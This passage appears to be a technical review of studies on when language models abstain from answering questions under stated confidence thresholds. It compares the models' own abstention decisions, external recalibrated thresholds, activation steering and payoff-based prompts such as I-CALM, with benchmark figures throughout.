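To find out where the decision goes wrong, Moon supplied the probability that the model's earlier answer was correct. The prompt showed the question, the answer and this probability, repeated the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model given "70%" should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. The twelve models averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means a perfect switch and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Some may have discounted the supplied probability, since two of the four families weighted their own estimate about as heavily. When the question and answer were removed,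 leaving only an abstract choice, the average rose to 0.182.

Larger models were better at this exercise, but their skill didn't carry over to real questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, yet raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention on real questions by only 3.4 points. A model can also earn a good score without following the threshold. OLMo 2 32B clearly beat always abstaining at t = 0.75, although its abstention rate stayed between 36% and 40% at every threshold. A developer has to check separately how often a model abstains, whether that rate changes with t, and which questions the model declines.

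### Moving the threshold outside the model

Moon also tested letting the model answer every question while software decided which answers to show. In a fresh chat, the model judged whether its answer was true or false. The software read the token probability of "true", recalibrated it with isotonic regression on questions with known answers, and showed the answer if the result exceeded t. The table compares this method with the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" line, averaged over the twelve models. The gain is per question, relative to always abstaining.

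| t | Coverage, own decision | Coverage, outside threshold | Accuracy, own | Accuracy, outside | Gain, own | Gain, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

Because software now applies the rule, coverage necessarily falls as the threshold rises. The gain is large at t = 0.5, where the models had been withholding many answers that were more likely right than wrong. At 0.75 the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and at 0.9 neither approach is much better than never answering. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, the outside signal was not clearly better at picking the right ones, so most of the benefit came from answering more often.

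These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the outside threshold, because the recalibration used labels from the same collection of questions. Moon then fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has many obscure questions. At t = 0.75, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions and did worse than always abstaining. It also did worse than the models' own decisions, by 0.071 per question. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the conversion was too cautious, but this did less harm, and at t = 0.5 it still beat the models' own decisions by 0.104. Both errors are consistent with the earlier point that a conversion depends on how hard the questions used to fit it were. A developer who can't get labels from real use should therefore prefer to fit on questions that are harder than the ones users will ask.

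The number of labels matters too. For OLMo 3 7B at t = 0.75, a conversion fitted on 100 labelled answers did worse than always abstaining, while one fitted on 200 did slightly better. Without recalibration, applying a threshold of 0.75 to the raw probability of "true" scored an average of 0.650, well below the 0.75 for never answering.

Training the model to follow thresholds is difficult. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples at t = 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at thresholds between and below those values. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64%, 27% and 5% at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at t = 0.75 made both versions answer more than 90% of questions. The same two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at the untrained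 threshold of 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining, so not every model fails in this way.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) reports quite different findings. The researchers turned SimpleQA into four-option multiple choice and gave models 1,000 of the questions in several phases.

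In phase 1, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the temperature-scaled token probability of the choice and separately asked for a rating on the ten-level verbal scale described earlier. They took both measures before mentioning abstaining.

Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. A rise of 0.1 in its phase 1 confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. In standardised units, the effect of confidence was 0.99, roughly ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text.

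The study reports that GPT-4o's own cutoff, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain, is about 77%. But the study's coefficients for confidence alone put the cutoff at 2.746 ÷ 4.871, or about 56%. Confidence and abstention are linked whichever figure is right, but developers shouldn't rely on the 77%.

The verbal rating helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token probability. It did so although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. An ordinal rating can therefore help predict what a model will do even when it is a poor guide to whether the model's answer is right.

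In Phase 3, the researchers averaged Gemma 3 27B's internal activations separately over 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, and used the difference between the averages as a "confidence" direction. They then added or subtracted that direction while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence, 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, and about 28% with no intervention. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence accounted for 26%.

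The intervention clearly controls abstention, but it is less certain that it works through confidence in the answer. The researchers sorted questions into confident and unconfident by the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option, so the direction may partly represent a tendency to choose "abstain". The 67% figure has a similar weakness because its measure of confidence compares the same two probabilities. The model abstains exactly when the abstention option is the most probable, so this measure is nearly the same as the outcome. The accuracy figures add to the doubt. As the push changed from low to high confidence, coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, but accuracy fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the model had been withholding its least reliable answers, it should have been much more accurate on the 33.5% of questions it still answered.

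Phase 4 most closely resembles Moon's experiment. The model was instructed to rate its confidence silently from 0 to 100, answer if the rating was above a stated threshold, and otherwise choose option 5. Abstention rose with the threshold. Under the fitted model, if GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 50%, it abstains about 79% of the time at a threshold of 90%. The standardised effects of the threshold (1.03) and confidence (1.09) were almost equal.

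GPT-4o still didn't follow the rule. When its confidence was 80% and the stated threshold was only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Moon notes that it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, which even a blind guess among four options would meet. The models also differed in how much weight they gave their own confidence relative to the threshold. The fitted weights ranged from 0.66 for Gemma to 1.80 for GPT-4o, where 1 means that the two count equally.

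### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, models departed from the stated rule, but the results differ on whether the threshold has any real effect. Model size is the obvious explanation for this difference. The phase 4 models had between 27 and 671 billion parameters, except for GPT-4o, whose size is undisclosed, while Moon's main models had at most 8 billion. The case study by Kalai and colleagues supports this explanation, because it used the same rule as Moon and similar questions. Its frontier models abstained more at 0.9 than at 0.75, but when Moon gave four of the small models questions from a checked version of SimpleQA, none did so detectably.

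But size can't be the whole explanation. Moon's two 32-billion-parameter models, slightly larger than Gemma 3 27B, moved by less than one point with the "I abstain" line. Gemma's abstention rate also barely changed with the prompt that worked for GPT-4o. It stayed below 5% until the threshold reached 80%, and the overall effect of the threshold was not statistically significant. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. These choices are reasonable for studying how abstention works once it occurs, but they make the results a poor guide to how often a developer's first prompt will work.

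The task may matter as well. In phase 4, models abstained by writing a 5 instead of another digit, and the prompt broke the decision into steps (rate, compare, then answer or pass). Moon's models had to produce a name or a date in free text and were given only the rule. They also responded more to the threshold when choosing between two letters with no question attached than when making the same choice with a real answer in view. Testing both prompts on the same questions, in small and large models, would separate these explanations.

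So far, capable models given explicit steps seem to use something like confidence when they abstain, and a stated threshold can shift how much confidence they require before answering. Neither study supports relying on a model to apply the exact threshold stated in the prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* likewise found earlier that models kept answering doubtful questions as the penalty for wrong answers rose.

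### Paying models to abstain

Zong and colleagues used a prompt called I-CALM to try to improve the model's own decision about whether to answer. The prompt lists a payoff of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also includes a request for a confidence between 0 and 1 and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The model never receives any points, so the payoffs work only as instructions.

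For payoffs of α for a right answer, −β for a wrong one and γ for abstaining, the implied threshold is:

t = (β + γ) ÷ (α + β)

Here that is 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7. After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. They scored its choices as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, which is 1 for perfect choices and 0 for random ones.

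The table shows GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The last column applies the announced payoffs to the published results.

| Method | Coverage | Wrong among given answers | Wrong minus right withheld | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 0.044 | −0.05 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.345 | 0.45 |
| Outside threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.482 | 0.37 |
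| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.444 | 0.34 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0.40 |

I-CALM improves greatly on the plain question, but by its own payoffs GPT-5 mini still does worse than if it never answered, because only 64.5% of the answers it gives are right, below the 70% threshold. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.37) and Llama 3 8B (0.21) also do worse than never answering. Simply permitting the model to say "I don't know" gave GPT-5 mini a higher payoff than I-CALM did, but this method is unreliable, since it made Llama 3 8B abstain on 99.8% of questions.

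Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM was on average 28.7% better at choosing which answers to withhold than an external threshold on stated confidence with the same coverage. Most of that gain comes from Llama 3 8B, whose score rose from 0.275 with the threshold to 0.490 with I-CALM. Gemini's score rose from 0.328 to 0.380, and GPT-5 mini's fell. Letting the model decide may therefore help most when its stated confidence is a poor signal.

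For GPT-5 mini, removing the payoffs from the prompt raised coverage to 76%, and 43% of the given answers were wrong. Without the principles, the figures were 68% and 42%. Without the request for a confidence rating, coverage dropped to 25%, and the model withheld many right answers along with the wrong ones. Asking for a rating can therefore improve the decision whether to answer, even if the software never uses the rating.

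The reward for abstaining had far more influence than the other two payoffs. In tests without the principles, the researchers made one payoff at a time a hundred times larger:

| Right / wrong / abstain | Implied threshold | Share of wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.70 | 48% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.01 | 40% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 0.99 | 47% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | above 1 | 78% |

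A model that maximised its payoff would answer almost every question in the second row and almost none in the third, but GPT-5 mini behaved nearly the same in both. In the last row it should never have answered, since abstaining earned 40 times as much as a correct answer.

The strong effect of the reward seems to conflict with Moon's results, where t was itself a reward for abstaining and raising it changed little. Moon's interpretation is that models respond to whether a prompt rewards abstaining but respond little to the size of the reward. The last row suggests that GPT-5 mini does respond to the size when it is extremely large. Between 0.5 and 0.9, the range most applications would use, a developer who wants a particular error rate will probably have to test different payoffs on labelled questions, because the arithmetic that defines the threshold doesn't predict what the model will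 do.
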